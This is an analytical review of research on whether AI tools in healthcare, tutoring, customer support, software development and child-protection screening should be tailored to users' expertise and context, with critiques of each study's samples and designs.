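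Yesil's headline overstates the finding. A study may have left out continuing oversight that was in place, particularly if it was about the model's accuracy. Twelve is also a small number. Even if the twelve were a random sample of deployments and none had formal oversight, up to about 22% of all deployments could still have it. The finding is more worrying as a sign of priorities, because the Thai clinics and the Indian programme both show that important problems appear only once staff are using the system.

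Published guidance may be part of the reason. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks and reporting guidelines for developing and evaluating decision support. Nine made no recommendation about involving health professionals, and none suggested involving them in preparing the data or in monitoring the product after it reaches the market.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey of the research, covers 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Eighty-eight were about interpreting images and other diagnostic data. Only 11 had designs that focused on how an organisation introduces a system and keeps it working. Six proposed continuing monitoring and quality checks. Strong and colleagues conclude that studies often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely test them, so policies expect human oversight with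 little evidence about whether it works. The EU AI Act, for example, will require oversight of high-risk medical AI.

About 86% of the 140 studies reported positive results. Strong and colleagues warn against reading this as a measure of how well AI works, because the studies counted different things as success, from accuracy on a set of scans to clinicians' willingness to use the software. Some qualitative studies also found that clinicians had to check the AI's output, deal with false alarms, write down their reasons and explain the system to colleagues, work that ordinary measures of speed leave out. A tool that saves a radiologist two minutes per scan but adds three minutes of follow-up work for a nurse would count as a success if researchers timed only the radiologist.

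Strong and colleagues recommend adapting the level of support to the user's experience and context. They saw signs that less experienced clinicians gain more from AI, but describe this as a hypothesis because they did not systematically extract results by expertise. Yu and colleagues looked for such a pattern among radiologists in their X-ray experiment and did not find one, which is a reason to treat the hypothesis with caution.

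### Why field studies rarely isolate the effect of fit

Fitting a system to its setting, like tailoring it to users, needs to be tested by comparing two versions of the same AI, in this case in similar places. Hardly any field study makes this comparison. Korom and colleagues compared a fitted tool with no tool, and Raumviboonsuk and colleagues compared the AI with specialists. Beede and colleagues saw what was going wrong, and their team changed the referral rule during the study, which was right for the patients but left no clinics under the old rule for comparison.

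Part of the problem is that there are few field trials of any kind. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the American regulator had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. A company that can sell a device without showing that it helps patients has little reason to pay for a trial comparing two versions of it.

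The statistics are also harder than in a laboratory. A clinic's lighting, staffing and referral rules affect all its patients together, so researchers have to assign whole clinics to one version or the other. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, and each additional patient there adds less information than a patient somewhere new. If a study has n patients, with m at each clinic, and a share ρ of the variation in results lies between clinics, the number of independent patients that would provide the same information is:

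n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Raumviboonsuk and colleagues had 7,651 patients at nine sites, or about 850 per site. If differences between sites accounted for 5% of the variation in a result, a comparison of two versions across those sites would provide only about as much information as 176 independent patients. Photographing another thousand people at the same sites would barely help, while adding nine more sites would roughly double that number. Adding sites is expensive because each needs equipment, training and an observer.

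Fitting a system to a clinic or hospital also tends to involve several changes at once. A hospital that adjusts the threshold usually also trains its staff, appoints someone to answer questions and fixes slow computers. If errors fall, any of these changes could be the reason. Researchers could vary them one at a time, but each would need its own group of clinics, and managers are unlikely to leave a known problem unfixed for the sake of the comparison.

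## What different users say they need

Interviews cost much less than field trials, and researchers can use them to ask about systems that don't exist yet. Much of the case for context-sensitive design therefore relies on what people say they need, often in interviews with fewer than twenty people.

### How much clinicians want to know

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) analyses interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about decision-support software that predicts how patients will do or recommends a treatment. The clinicians came from five specialties and worked at academic medical centres or specialised institutes. The experts developed such software or helped hospitals introduce it.

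The team had already analysed these interviews for common themes in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026). Both groups thought clinicians should know which patients a model had learned from, so that they could judge whether their own patient was similar. Participants also wanted performance figures that help with a clinical decision, specific warnings about misuse, and a short summary with further details on request.

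The reanalysis focused more on differences. Drawing on science and technology studies, which examines how technology and social arrangements shape each other, it found that no "universally fixed" package of information would suit every clinician. Some clinicians wanted to know more about how developers had built and tested a model, while others found the information they received too technical. Most clinicians cared about what to do with an output and how much weight to give it, whereas the AI experts concentrated on performance figures. One expert concluded that "you can never make something that is good for everyone" after meeting some doctors who would never open a second system and others who would if it helped them.

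The two papers are compatible, but they count as one set of evidence because the list of shared needs and the argument that needs vary both come from the same 16 conversations. The group included only one cardiologist and one radiologist, so nobody can tell whether a difference between them comes from their specialties or their personalities. The clearest contrast is between clinicians, who use the software, and AI experts, who make it. That contrast is a good reason for developers not to trust their own sense of what matters, but it doesn't show that different users need different versions of the software.

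One person's preferences could also vary with the task. The researchers showed everybody three sample information sheets about a model. One clinician preferred the sheet that resembled an academic paper for background reading, and a shorter one for use in the clinic. Software that always showed this clinician a single format based on seniority would sometimes show the wrong one, but a layered display could serve both purposes.

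AI experts thought it safest to lock the software so that it can't be used for patients outside the model's scope, but some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves when to use it. One clinician described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to see how a fitter patient might respond to treatment. A lock based on age would not prevent this, since the software receives only the age the doctor types. The doctor is in effect tailoring the tool by hand, and nobody has checked whether the altered prediction is any better.

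*Clinicians’ Voice* describes earlier interviews in which pathologists asked what data a tool had learned from and how cautious its decisions tended to be, and another study in which practitioners worried that AI would add to their workload. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations matter most for establishing trust at the start. As clinicians gain expertise and get used to a tool, they rely more on whether it has proved useful, so the same person might want a full explanation in the first month and none in the second year.

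### One explanation for experts and another for trainees

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, took place at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system.

A 46-year-old radiologist objected that the software didn't distinguish between kinds of user: "Right now, it's all the same." In a design exercise during the same session, the radiologist sketched two explanations, one for experts and one for trainees. According to Lee and colleagues, experts wanted a brief signal to quickly support or challenge their own judgement, while less experienced workers needed a fuller rationale to learn from. A younger physician recalled that during training, the tools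 had been too opaque to learn from.

This is the most direct request for tailoring by expertise in any of these studies. But the version for trainees is an experienced radiologist's idea of what they need, and none of the six healthcare workers is listed as a trainee. In Zhu and colleagues' recordings, seniors examined the detailed charts more than juniors did, which is weak evidence for nearly the opposite. Both could be right if experts usually want a short answer but want all the data when the answer looks wrong.

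### When the software makes the decision

In Lee and colleagues' study, the healthcare workers made the final decision themselves, whereas in finance, software approved or refused loans and workers had to tell the customers. One banker wanted to know what a refused customer could change: "Which levers do I need to pull?" Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a medical-insurance problem, circumstances the software gave them little way to record.

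The explanation here is for the customer, so adjusting it to the banker's expertise would not meet the need. Even a banker who understood the system perfectly would need something to tell the customer.

In the management group, software assigned shifts and tasks or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow. A crew member at a multinational chain asked why one colleague was "always, always at the bar". Explaining a single shift wouldn't answer that question, because it is about a pattern over many shifts. The same crew member missed talking to managers and other workers, who used to settle such questions together. A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system's output caused problems for everyone else. Individual settings can't resolve this conflict because the workers share one schedule.

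Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases in which workers answer for decisions the software makes. They want organisations to decide deliberately who has authority and who takes responsibility before installing a system. They acknowledge that each arrangement came mainly from one industry, which is a serious limitation. Bankers may want explanations they can pass on to customers because the software makes the decisions, or because they deal with customers all day. A study of doctors who have to tell patients about an automated refusal of treatment could help separate these two reasons.

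### Language, time and skill

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, go furthest in asking for AI to adapt to each user. They propose principles for "explanatory AI", which would help people understand why a recommendation makes sense in their work, not only how the algorithm reached it. They interviewed and observed six German home-care nursing staff during their shifts, and separately interviewed six AI experts.

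The nursing staff had little interest in algorithms. They wanted help with wording their records, videos of tasks such as applying a bandage, and instructions that sounded like advice from a colleague. Language was a major difficulty. One participant mentioned four trainees from India who struggled despite German lessons, and the researchers noted that some staff avoided writing records for fear of making mistakes. Staff tolerated longer explanations on quiet evening shifts but wanted "the bottom line" when they were busy.

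Meske and colleagues conclude that systems should adapt in real time to a user's expertise, language, culture and disabilities. The case for adapting to language is strong, since a nurse who reads little German can't use instructions in German. But the nurse could choose a language from a menu and press a button to switch between the short and long explanations, without the software having to infer what the nurse is like. One of the AI experts pointed out the difficulty with inferring expertise: "the AI doesn't really know what my knowledge level is".

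The study's design also made variation easy to find. The researchers asked the care provider to pick staff with different qualifications and language backgrounds, and they chose adaptation as one of their five themes on theoretical grounds before analysing the interviews. This is a sensible way to discover what kinds of need exist, but not how common they are. The resulting principles come with mock-up screens, which nobody has yet tested with nurses.

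In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave a working prototype to sixteen professionals in heart rehabilitation and exercise counselling. Each professional looked at a year of invented data on activity, sleep and blood pressure for six fictional patients at risk of heart disease. A language model summarised the data for three of the patients. The professionals adjusted an exercise plan for each patient, then tried a chatbot that drew charts on request.

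Fifteen of the 16 participants found the summaries valuable. Several wanted to control what the summaries covered, for example by choosing one or two measures to follow for a particular patient, or by asking whether blood pressure rose in weeks with less exercise. These requests depend more on the patient than on the professional. One participant said the summaries made little difference to someone who could already read the charts, but would be very good for a general practitioner.

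Pakianathan and colleagues recommend separate modes for novices and experts, but their participants were all between 23 and 42 and included no general practitioners. Several participants predicted that older colleagues would find AI harder to adopt. The researchers warn that this is a perception and could reinforce a stereotype.

Requests for tailoring often come from people speaking for somebody else. The radiologist spoke for trainees, the exercise specialist for general practitioners, and a participant in the German study for older caregivers. They may well be right, since they work with these people, but a team that builds a beginners' mode on their word alone has imagined a typical beginner, which is very close to what the critics accuse designers of doing.

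### Who decides what counts as human-centred

In *Where is the human in human-centered AI?* (2023), Bingley, Curtis and colleagues surveyed 75 AI developers and 130 users to see whether the field's priorities match those of the people it is meant to serve. They sorted the answers into themes and compared them with published guidelines for human-centred AI. The social impact of AI was a defining feature of users' good experiences, but developers gave it less priority. Users also cared more about AI understanding them than about understanding AI themselves.

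If that is right, a developer could follow the guidelines on transparency carefully and still miss what users value most. It suggests that "human-centred" has largely meant what developers and guideline writers think humans need. But Bingley and colleagues compared users with developers, so their result supports the complaint about who gets consulted more than the complaint about designing for one kind of user, since all 130 users might want the same thing.

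*Human-Centered AI Design in Reality*, a 2023 interview study of practitioners at 12 Finnish AI companies, found that the companies got their user requirements mainly from clients. This may be one reason AI systems don't always meet users' needs, because clients are often not the users. For example, a hospital's managers may buy software that its nurses will operate. The practitioners' human-centred design work was also separate from technical development, so even correctly recorded requirements might not have affected the model.

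Lamberts, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians*, propose that professional groups should take the lead in defining which problems matter and what counts as quality. This is one of ten design principles they drew from interviews and focus groups. They interviewed 20 hospital physicians in the Netherlands about what doing their job well means and how AI might affect it. They then ran two focus groups of 15 people each at a symposium, with physicians, trainees, other hospital staff, policymakers and AI developers. The principle would give physicians more say, but patients and nurses might reasonably ask why they shouldn't have more say too.

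Another principle from Lamberts and colleagues is to "design for contextual diversity". They mean that, before building anything, a team should check whether the problem exists in academic, teaching and small hospitals and in different specialties, because it may look different in each. The check could lead to several designs, a single better one, or the discovery that only one hospital has the problem. They say that their sample is too small to establish differences between specialties or types of hospital, and that they have not tested the principles.

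### Needs that recur and needs that belong to a role

Across these studies, nearly every group wanted information it could act on. Doctors wanted to know how far to rely on a prediction, bankers what to tell a customer, and nurses how to justify what they had written. Hardly anyone except the AI experts asked for an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Users also often mentioned being short of time and wanting to depart from the AI when it had missed something about the case. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of 21 qualitative case studies, similarly found that clinicians often struggled to apply a system's features to their tasks, and doubted its assessments because it lacked information they had about the patient.

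Other needs came mainly from one kind of work.

| User | Need |
|---|---|
| Radiologist | Warnings that image quality or unfamiliar data may make the AI unreliable |
| Bank staff | Reasons and next steps to pass on to the customer |
| Crew at a multinational chain | The rule behind task assignments over many shifts |
| Home-care nursing staff | Plain language, translation and help with wording records |
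| Heart rehabilitation specialists | Links between kinds of data, such as exercise and blood pressure |

Most rows of the table cover users of different products. A banker and a radiologist use different software, so the difference between their needs is a reason to study each product's users properly, as ISO's standard already requires. It doesn't show that either product should work differently for different users. The evidence for that is narrower and comes mainly from nursing staff who differ in language and skill, clinicians who want different amounts of detail, and specialists who think generalists need more help than specialists do.

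Several of these differences also depend on the situation. A nurse may want only the conclusion at noon but the full explanation in the evening. Hospitals could meet many of these needs with one configurable system, as Zając proposed for chest X-rays, without sorting staff into types.

### What people want and what helps them

The samples in these studies were small and not random, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Fifteen of 16 opinions were favourable, but even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be as low as 70% at the usual 95% confidence level. Only eight of the 26 clinicians whom Mingels and colleagues invited took part, and people who volunteer for AI research tend to be keener on it than their colleagues.

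It is even harder to interpret the absence of a need from interviews. If one clinician in ten has a particular need, there is a 43% chance that none of eight will have it. A theme that one physician in ten would raise has an 81% chance of being absent from any two interviews, yet Lamberts and colleagues concluded that they had found all the main themes when two further interviews produced nothing new.

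Even in a larger sample, people may prefer support that doesn't help them. In the heart rehabilitation study, participants rated their workload at 24.5 out of 100 with the summaries and 27.4 without, and their confidence in the exercise plans at 4.38 and 4.27 out of 5. Neither workload nor ease of use differed significantly. Participants had no strict time limit, which may have hidden some benefit, but nobody judged whether the plans were better with the summaries. Participants who trusted the summaries more were also more confident in their plans, which is reassuring only if the summaries were trustworthy. One participant noticed that a summary had put a patient's blood pressure in the wrong category.

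Interviewees request explanations more than anything else, but explanations can do harm. Digital Health Insights reported in August 2026 on an experiment in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed pictures of skin lesions. Adding an explanation to the AI's prediction sometimes did more harm than good, perhaps because explanations are so persuasive. Meske and colleagues allow for this by insisting that an explanation be true and medically valid as well as plausible to the user. Interviews can establish only whether an explanation seems plausible. As with cognitive forcing, users' preferences can differ from what makes them accurate.

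What people say they need also reflects what they are used to. The Dutch clinicians liked the information sheet that looked like an academic paper, apparently because they were used to reading papers. Some participants suggested describing models with P values, which doctors learn about in training, although a P value doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. Mingels and colleagues acknowledge that many of the clinicians did not seem to understand AI deeply, which may have made it hard for them to say what they needed. Most of the physicians Lamberts and colleagues interviewed rarely used AI in routine care, so they were partly predicting how they would feel about tools they hadn't tried.

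Some needs exist only because of how an organisation has divided the work. Bankers ask for better explanations because the bank has the software make the decision and leaves them to tell the customer. If the bank let them reconsider a refusal after a medical bankruptcy, they might ask for the customer's full record instead. Several of the heart rehabilitation specialists were happy for AI to suggest general activity tips but not to prescribe exercise, which their own training qualifies them to do. They may be making a sound judgement about safety or trying to protect their profession, and an interviewer cannot reliably tell which.

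## Evidence from schools, customer service, software and child protection

In tutoring, customer support and some kinds of programming, newer or weaker workers have gained more from AI than their colleagues. In Yu and colleagues' X-ray experiment, by contrast, neither experience nor skill reliably predicted who gained. The studies outside medicine tend to be larger, and many measure results in ordinary work, such as whether a pupil passed a lesson. But most, like the medical experiments, gave everyone the same tool.

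### An assistant for tutors

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested an AI assistant for tutors who teach mathematics by text chat. The tutors worked for an American company, FEV Tutor, and taught children in grades 3 to 6 who had fallen behind. When a pupil made a mistake, the tutor could press a button to see three suggested replies, then edit one, ask for new ones or pick another teaching strategy. The researchers built the assistant from what experienced teachers said while thinking aloud about pupils' mistakes.

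The researchers randomly assigned 388 tutors to get the assistant and 395 to work without it. Over about seven weeks in spring 2024, the tutors taught 1,013 pupils in 4,136 sessions. Pupils had to pass a short test on each lesson before starting the next. They passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the assistant and 62% of sessions with the others. The researchers estimate that actually using the assistant raised the pass rate by 14 points, which implies that tutors who had it used it in fewer than a third of their sessions.

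The company had already rated its tutors by watching a sample of their sessions. The assistant raised the pass rate from 56% to 65% among the lowest-rated third of tutors, and from 61% to 68% among the least experienced third. Higher-rated and more experienced tutors gained less.

Wang and colleagues report whether each group's gain was significant, but not whether the gains differed from one another. The overall margin of error allows a rough check, if each third of the tutors taught a third of the sessions. Chance would then produce a gap as large as the one between the lowest-rated tutors and the rest about 2% of the time. For the gap between the least experienced tutors and the rest, it would do so about 16% of the time. Watching tutors at work therefore seems a better guide to who will gain than how long they have been in the job.

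The trial is good evidence that tutors differ in how much they gain from the assistant. It tested only one assistant, so it provides no evidence that tutors need different ones. It also didn't compare the assistant with an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show how much the experienced teachers' reasoning contributed to the gains.

The pupils' scores on end-of-year tests did not improve significantly, though the trial was short and most pupils switched between tutors with and without the assistant. Some tutors found its suggestions "too smart" and had to simplify them for younger children. Current models would probably be better at suiting their suggestions to a child's age. They might also help strong tutors more than this assistant did, so the gap in gains between weak and strong tutors may not last.

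### When a chatbot gives away the answer

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a chatbot among nearly a thousand high school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Some students used GPT-4 much as they would use ChatGPT. Others used a version that had hints from teachers and instructions to guide students without giving away the answer. The rest had only their books and notes. All of them then took an exam without AI.

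During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the guiding version scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the guiding version did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

This is the clearest evidence from any of these sectors that a design fitted to its purpose can do better. However, the guiding version was fitted to the purpose of the work, and every student who used it got the same one. It also prevented harm without improving exam results. And it differed from the ordinary chatbot in two ways, because teachers had given it correct solutions and common mistakes as well as telling it to hold back answers.

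GPT-4 sometimes got these problems wrong. Current models would rarely make mistakes at this level, so the guiding version's advantage during practice has probably shrunk. The harm to later work is more likely to last, because a student can copy a right answer as easily as a wrong one.

Recent research on programmers supports this. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had people write code with AI agents, which carry out a whole task on request, and then extend the code without them. The agents helped with the first task, but people understood the resulting code less well and were poorly prepared to extend it. Those who pasted in prompts or automatically accepted the agent's edits tended to understand least, although people who were already struggling may have been more likely to work that way. Participants preferred to use the agents even though they knew they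 understood less.

This may not matter for a programmer who will never look at the code again, but it does matter to a school when a student skips the reasoning.

### How teachers and software can share control

In a teacher-adjustable system, the teacher decides how much of the teaching to leave to the software. *Supporting Personalized Lifelong Learning with Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by Gharahighehi, Van Schoors and colleagues, describes a six-level scale by the education researcher Inge Molenaar that runs from full teacher control to full software control. A teacher can choose a different level for each task or activity. For example, a teacher might let software mark spelling tests without checking the marks, accept or reject the reading exercises it chooses, and plan class discussions without it.

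Many such systems estimate what each pupil knows from the pupil's earlier answers, a method called knowledge tracing. Suppose the software starts with a 50% chance that a pupil can add fractions. A pupil who can do it gets an exercise right 90% of the time, and one who can't guesses right 20% of the time. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds that the pupil has the skill by 90/20, or 4.5. The estimated chance rises to 82% after one correct answer, 95% after two and 99% after three. (Working systems usually also allow for learning between exercises.)

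The software does this calculation, and the teacher can set the threshold of certainty at which a pupil moves on. At 80%, a pupil moves on after one correct answer, while 98% takes three. A teacher might choose the lower threshold for revision and the higher one for a skill that the rest of the year depends on. The system adapts its estimate of knowledge to each pupil, and the teacher can configure how it uses that estimate.

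Sharing control this way also lets the teacher correct the software. If pupils do the exercises with a chatbot open, they may get 90% right whether or not they can add fractions. A correct answer then leaves the odds unchanged, so the estimate should stay at 50%. Software that doesn't account for the chatbot will still report 99% after three correct answers. A teacher who saw the chatbot on the screen can override that estimate.

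Pupils can have some control too. Gharahighehi and colleagues cite early studies in which pupils learned more when they could choose the difficulty of their exercises and see the software's estimate of their skills. The researchers warn that some learners may find this too much responsibility, and that inexperienced learners may not be ready for full control. In another study they cite, teachers liked a GPT-based lesson planner but worried about relying on it too much.

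These are reasons to think that adjustable systems could work, but they are weaker evidence than a trial comparing teachers who can adjust the software with teachers who get the same software with fixed settings. Personalising the help may have added nothing in the project with a million tutoring students, which is a reason not to expect too much.

### New and experienced customer-support agents

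*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that the worker could use, change or ignore. Because some workers got it months before others, the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. They measured productivity by the number of problems each worker solved per hour.

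According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), the average gain was 14–15%, and novices gained 34%. The most experienced and skilled workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The assistant was trained on the company's past chats, including which replies its best workers gave. A novice could therefore use replies that would otherwise have taken months to learn, while the best workers mostly got their own methods back. If so, the difference in gains depended on the assistant's training data as well as on the user. An assistant trained on knowledge that nobody at the company had might have helped both groups.

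The small loss of quality among the best workers is a better argument for tailoring than the large gain among novices, because it suggests that the right choice depends on what a company values. A company that cares more about quality than speed might do best to give the assistant to novices but not to its best workers, while one that counts only solved problems would give it to everybody. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not test a second version, such as one that helped experienced workers only when they asked.

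The assistant used a model from the GPT-3 family, which is now very old. A current model might supply more product knowledge than the best support worker has, which would change who gains. It could also handle many customers alone and pass on only the hard cases. The company would then need to decide which worker should get each case, as in learning to defer, and the wording of suggestions would matter less.

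### Experienced programmers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they knew extremely well, having worked on them for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

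Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

The programmers could leave the AI off even for tasks on which they were allowed to use it. In effect, each had a configurable system and could have avoided the slowdown by using AI only where it saved time, but they couldn't tell where that was. This is a serious problem for designs that let users choose the settings, because the programmers' expertise in their work did not make them good judges of the tool.

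The slowdown was greater on tasks the programmers knew more about, which fits the idea that AI has less to offer people who already know the answer. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to establish such differences. It also included no beginners, so it can't show that experts gain less than beginners. The projects were unusually large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and the programmers said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

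*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an outside reanalysis, finds that if the effects of AI vary between trials as much as effects in economics do, the average effect, given this trial, could plausibly be anything from 55% less time to 193% more. The range depends heavily on that assumption, but the reanalysis is right that a single trial in one unusual setting is weak evidence about programmers elsewhere.

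### What newer coding tools changed

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In its update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% among ten programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4% among 47 new recruits. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

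The change since the first trial, from 19% slower to 18% faster, is probably real. If the two trials are treated as independent, a rough calculation shows that chance would produce a swing this large about 2% of the time. The gap between returning programmers and new recruits could easily be due to chance.

METR thinks the second experiment probably understates the gain. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

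TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found an average speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where the programmer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The highest estimate for any one programmer was 25%. The post gives no margins of error, and TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. Still, the difference is weak evidence that by late 2025 programmers had some idea of which tasks suited AI.

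Later evidence mostly suggests larger gains, though it is less rigorous. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged AI's effect in the first trial.

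In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR estimates that seven of its technical staff were between 1.5 and 13 times faster on tasks they did with Claude Code in January 2026. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit. The spread is wide for seven people at one organisation, but some of it may reflect how many agents each person ran at once, a habit that others could copy.

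A better model can also make a large difference without any tailoring. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was one task, and everyone had AI, so the result can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown. But it suggests that the slowdown reflects the tools of early 2025 and is a poor basis for deciding what experts need now.

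### Which programmers gain depends on the tool

Less experienced programmers seem to gain more from autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types. MIT Sloan describes a study of an AI coding assistant introduced at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer, in which less experienced programmers used it more and gained more. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* reports that the average gain in output was 26%.

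A trial at Google had a slightly different result. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 engineers a complex task and estimated that three AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Engineers who spent more of their day on code were faster with AI. This is compatible with the earlier result, because time spent coding isn't the same as experience. Senior engineers may spend much of the day in meetings.

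Less experienced workers had been more likely to accept suggestions from autocomplete, but agents may have reversed this pattern. The newsletter article *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study in which people with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted code from agents 6% more often. Perhaps experienced people give an agent clearer instructions, or can tell more quickly that its work is sound. Acceptance rates don't measure benefit, though, and a beginner who accepts everything may run into problems later.

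In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub through several generations of AI tools. They compared people who adopted AI with similar people a year earlier. Commits (saved sets of changes to code) rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once people also had agents that worked alongside them, and 180% with agents that worked alone. The gains were larger for less active programmers.

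That last result doesn't settle whether beginners gain more, because an experienced manager may write code only occasionally. Percentages also favour people who start low. Somebody who goes from two commits a week to six has gained 200%, and somebody who goes from 20 to 44 has gained only 120%, but the second person has added six times as many commits. (These figures are invented.)

The same study found that the 180% rise in commits came with only a 30% rise in software releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code before anyone can use it. A tool that suits the person who writes the code may therefore burden the person who checks it, and sorting people who write code into beginners and experts would not reduce that burden.

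Some of the disagreement about who gains may also come from what researchers measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) found 187 measures across studies of coding assistants and productivity, with a typical study using about five. Results were more often positive when they were based on people's opinions than when they came from objective measures or statistical tests.

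None of these studies compared how beginners and experts each did with two versions of a coding tool. If the larger benefit has shifted from beginners to experts as agents replaced autocomplete, a product tailored to seniority in 2024 could already be wrong for both groups.

### Screening reports of child abuse

The best-known research on AI in child protection is about a statistical model that predates current chatbots. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. The model uses official records to give each report a risk score.

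*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) examines what happened when a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment did much worse when their AI failed.

One likely reason is that the staff had information that the model didn't. Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed workers at the same agency. The workers considered the details of the allegation and why the caller might be making it, neither of which was in the score. They also noticed that the model predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, while they had to judge whether the child was in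 danger now.

This strongly supports keeping a person in the decision and choosing someone with independent information. A physician who hears the same recording as the AI has much less to check it against. But the research does not show that different screeners need different displays. Everyone saw the same kind of score, and neither study compared designs. The mismatch between the score and the decision affected all the workers, so predicting something closer to immediate danger might help them all.

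A current language model could read a worker's notes of the call, which would remove part of the worker's advantage, but it couldn't use what the worker heard and didn't write down. A more capable model wouldn't fix the mismatch either, because even a very accurate forecast of removal within two years is not a judgement about the child's safety tonight.

*Towards Co-Designing a Continuous-Learning Human-AI Interface* (Daish, Micallef and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to design a tool that would help police find online grooming, in which adults win children's trust to abuse them. Police staff would correct the tool's classifications, and it would learn from their corrections. The team would interview linguists, machine-learning experts and police staff separately, show them prototypes, and then try to resolve differences between the groups.

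The plan accounts for differences between roles, but not for differences in experience. Daish and colleagues wanted to recruit people with more than ten years' experience. If newer officers also use the tool, they will get a design that experts chose and a model that may have learned mainly from experts' corrections. The paper has no results, so it can't show whether this would cause problems.

### Comparing the sectors

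| Sector | Differences between users | Comparison of designs | What better AI may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | Lower-rated tutors gained most | None | The small gain for good tutors |
| School mathematics | Not the main question | Guiding chatbot avoided the ordinary one's harm to later unaided work | Wrong answers during practice |
| Customer service | Novices gained most | None | The small gain for the best workers |
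| Software | Beginners gained more from autocomplete, perhaps not from agents | None by type of user | The slowdown among experts |
| Child protection | Not measured | None | The model's ignorance of the call |

Seniority seems to matter mainly as a sign of how a person's knowledge differs from what is available to the AI. The tutoring and customer-service assistants passed on the methods of skilled people, so they were most helpful to people who lacked those methods. The experienced programmers and the hotline staff knew things about their projects and callers that the AI had no access to. This would explain why the pattern differs from that in the X-ray experiment, where the AI and the radiologists worked from the same image. But this is an after-the-fact explanation that the studies weren't designed to test.

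If it is right, a label such as "novice" will go out of date whenever the AI gains a new ability. A company could instead check from time to time which tasks its staff do better with the current tool and which without it. It would have to measure the results rather than ask staff, because the programmers in METR's first trial were confident but wrong about their own results.

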